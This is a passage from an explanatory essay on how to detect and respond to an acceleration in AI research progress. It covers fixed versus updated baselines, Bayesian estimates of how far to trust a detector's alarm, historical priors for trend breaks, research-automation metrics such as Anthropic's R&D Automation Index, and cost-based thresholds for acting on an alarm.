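Anterola and colleagues insist on fixed baseline years, because a baseline that is continually updated with new data may never trigger an alarm. If growth sped up by 40% every year and analysts always compared it with the previous year, the ratio of current to baseline growth would stay at 1.4, even though after five years growth would be more than five times as fast as at the start. But a fixed baseline can't flag a second acceleration once the first has pushed the ratio over the threshold. Analysts can solve this by keeping the old baseline for the threshold and using a newer one to detect further changes.

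Without an audit, a rule that uses release dates gives companies a reason to delay releases to avoid an alarm. If Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back for another two months, the same 16 points would have taken 195 days, and the ratio would have been 1.8. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date when a model becomes available inside the company, since that is when it can start to speed up research, but outsiders rarely know this date.

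A company's own trend is the natural baseline for detecting whether its AI is speeding up its research, but it can cause a false alarm when the company is only catching up with others. METR's figure for Anthropic fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when the data included other developers. An industry-wide baseline would avoid some of these false alarms, but it could miss an acceleration at one company until that company led the field. OpenAI's choice of 2024 as its baseline makes its threshold especially demanding, because its models were already improving quickly by the end of that year.

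All three policies require AI to have contributed to the speed-up, but the five-times rule measures only the speed-up. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether scores on AI research tasks have also accelerated and whether growth in compute has changed. They also argue that faster progress may justify extra safety measures whatever the cause, because the risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and job losses grow with capability.

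That argument is convincing for measures against misuse, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is equally dangerous whether it came from automated research or a larger training run. The cause matters more for predicting whether the acceleration will last, but requiring proof of it before acting would be a mistake. Even METR's researchers, with 11 weeks of internal access, could only tentatively identify the cause of the speed-up.

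### How far to trust an alarm

In simulations without any acceleration, the detector that Ho and colleagues built raised an alarm in 38% of cases. Assume that it also catches 90% of real accelerations, and that progress really accelerates in 10% of the periods under watch. In 1,000 periods:

- 100 contain a real acceleration, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 900 do not, and the detector flags 342 of them.

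Of 432 alarms, 90 (21%) are real. An alarm therefore raises the probability of an acceleration from 10% to 21%. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since it lowers the probability to under 2%.

The result depends heavily on both the false positive rate and the prior, which is the probability of a real acceleration before the alarm. This table keeps the detection rate at 90%:

| Prior | 38% false positives | 14% false positives | 5% false positives |
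|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 25% | 49% |
| 10% | 21% | 42% | 67% |
| 30% | 50% | 73% | 89% |
| 50% | 70% | 87% | 95% |

The middle column uses the lowest false positive rate Ho and colleagues found in any setting. A stricter detector would also miss more real accelerations or find them later, so the right-hand column is optimistic.

### How often do trends really break?

AI Impacts' historical study of 38 technological trends offers one way to choose the prior. It found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century's worth of progress at once, including the first nuclear weapons, the George Washington Bridge and a high-temperature superconductor discovered in 1987. About a third of the trends had at least one such jump. But only 1.4% of new data points were jumps of this size, and a trend had one per thousand years on average.

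With a prior of 1.4%, only about 3% of alarms from a detector with a 38% false positive rate would be correct. Jumps may be even rarer in technology generally, because AI Impacts chose many of the trends on the suspicion that they contained one.

However, these figures don't fit AI thresholds well. A company threshold requires a lead of one year, not a hundred, and small jumps are much more common than enormous ones. When AI Impacts included smaller and less certain jumps, about half of the trends had at least one. The study also counted jumps in level, while the companies mainly worry about a lasting change in slope.

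AI's own record suggests a higher prior of about 25% a year, since Epoch AI's frontier series had one fairly clear acceleration in the four years from December 2021. But a single event is consistent with anything from under 1% a year to more than one acceleration a year. The 10% in the example lies between this estimate and the historical one, and there is no strong argument for that exact value.

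For a particular company, the prior should also reflect other evidence about that company. By October 2026, Anthropic's staff were running huge numbers of AI agents and reporting large productivity gains. An observer who already put the chance of an acceleration at 50% would raise it to 70% after the same alarm.

### What a second indicator adds

A second indicator multiplies the odds again. The first alarm is 0.90 ÷ 0.38 = 2.4 times as likely with a real acceleration as without one, which takes the odds from 1:9 to about 1:3.8. The effect of the second indicator depends on its quality and its independence:

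| Second indicator | Probability of a real acceleration |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| Alarm from an equally good, independent detector | 38% |
| Alarm from an equally good detector that shares some errors | 28% |
| Alarm from an independent detector with 70% detection and 5% false positives | 79% |
| Silence from an equally good, independent detector | 4% |

The third row assumes that when the first detector raises a false alarm, the second does so 60% of the time. Two capability indices would probably behave like this, because they draw on similar benchmarks. The fourth row is the most encouraging because a different kind of evidence with few false alarms adds more than another benchmark index, even if it misses almost a third of real accelerations.

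Waiting for both alarms means missing more accelerations. If two independent detectors each catch 90% of accelerations, both would catch only 81%, and with the detector in the fourth row this would fall to 63%. A company could instead start gathering the second kind of evidence after the first alarm.

### Measures of research automation

Evidence about how research gets done would be a useful second indicator, because it doesn't depend on benchmark scores. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics and suggest who could track each one. These bear most directly on whether AI is speeding up research:

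| Measure | Who could track it | Weakness as confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Companies | Shares errors with other benchmarks |
| Trials comparing people and AI | Companies | Takes a lot of work, so results are slow |
| Staff surveys | Companies, with outside help on design | People misjudge their own productivity |
| How researchers spend their time | Companies, with outside tracking software | Measures activity, not results |
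| Number of researchers | Companies and outsiders | Also changes with hiring plans |
| How a company divides its compute | Companies, governments and outsiders | Also changes with training methods |
| Share of research spending that goes to capital | Companies and governments | Also rises when a company buys more chips |

Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together, since each can compensate for another's weaknesses. For example, if a company's research output grew while its staff and compute grew at the usual rate, automation would become a more likely explanation. Companies may consider some of this information too sensitive to publish, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect it confidentially and perhaps release only industry totals.

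Surveys are the easiest to run and probably the least reliable. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied partly on a survey of staff who used Anthropic's models. METR concluded that the survey gave little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, and asked for indicators that would give earlier warning. It also pointed out that the report's argument had missed the possibility that research could speed up substantially long before AI automated all of it.

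Anthropic has since developed something closer to what METR asked for. Its R&D Automation Index rates each kind of research work from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, the model completes most of a task from a general instruction, under human oversight. BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the measured work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. No area had reached AL5.

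A rise from 1% to 26% in six months is large, but it doesn't directly measure how much faster research has become. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, since AI is at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. It could also be smaller if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments. The index also isn't based on a standard method, and Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's own work. Its history is too short for a baseline. The index would be much more useful if other companies regularly published comparable figures, as Anthropic proposes.

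### Matching the response to the probability

An alarm can justify action even if it has only a one-in-five chance of being real. If an unnecessary response causes a loss of one unit and a missed acceleration causes a loss of L units, responding is worthwhile when L is greater than (1 − p) ÷ p, where p is the probability that the alarm is real. At 21%, the loss from a missed acceleration has to be only about four times the loss from an unnecessary response. Retesting a model, refitting the baseline or giving outside evaluators access easily meets that condition because little is lost if the alarm is false. Halting a training run unnecessarily would cause a far greater loss, so it would need stronger evidence or a much greater danger. Chan and colleagues warn that fast progress could push governments into hasty restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce.

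The right threshold also depends on how long the response takes. If a company progresses at 1.9 times its old rate, its lead over the old trend grows by 0.9 months every month. If better security takes six months to build, the lead grows by 5.4 months in the meantime. A company that wants the work finished by the time it is 12 months ahead would have to start when it is about 6.6 months ahead. By the calculation from Opus 4.5, Anthropic had passed that point with Mythos Preview in April, although Anthropic's own fitted line put the model only about four months ahead.

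At five times the old rate, the lead would grow by 24 months during the same six months of work, so the company would have to start that work before its scores showed any acceleration. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is backward-looking in this way, since a model can speed up research only after the jump in scores that it represents. For a rapid acceleration, only a threshold that includes expected progress, as Anthropic's does, leaves time to prepare, though this kind is also the hardest for outsiders to check.
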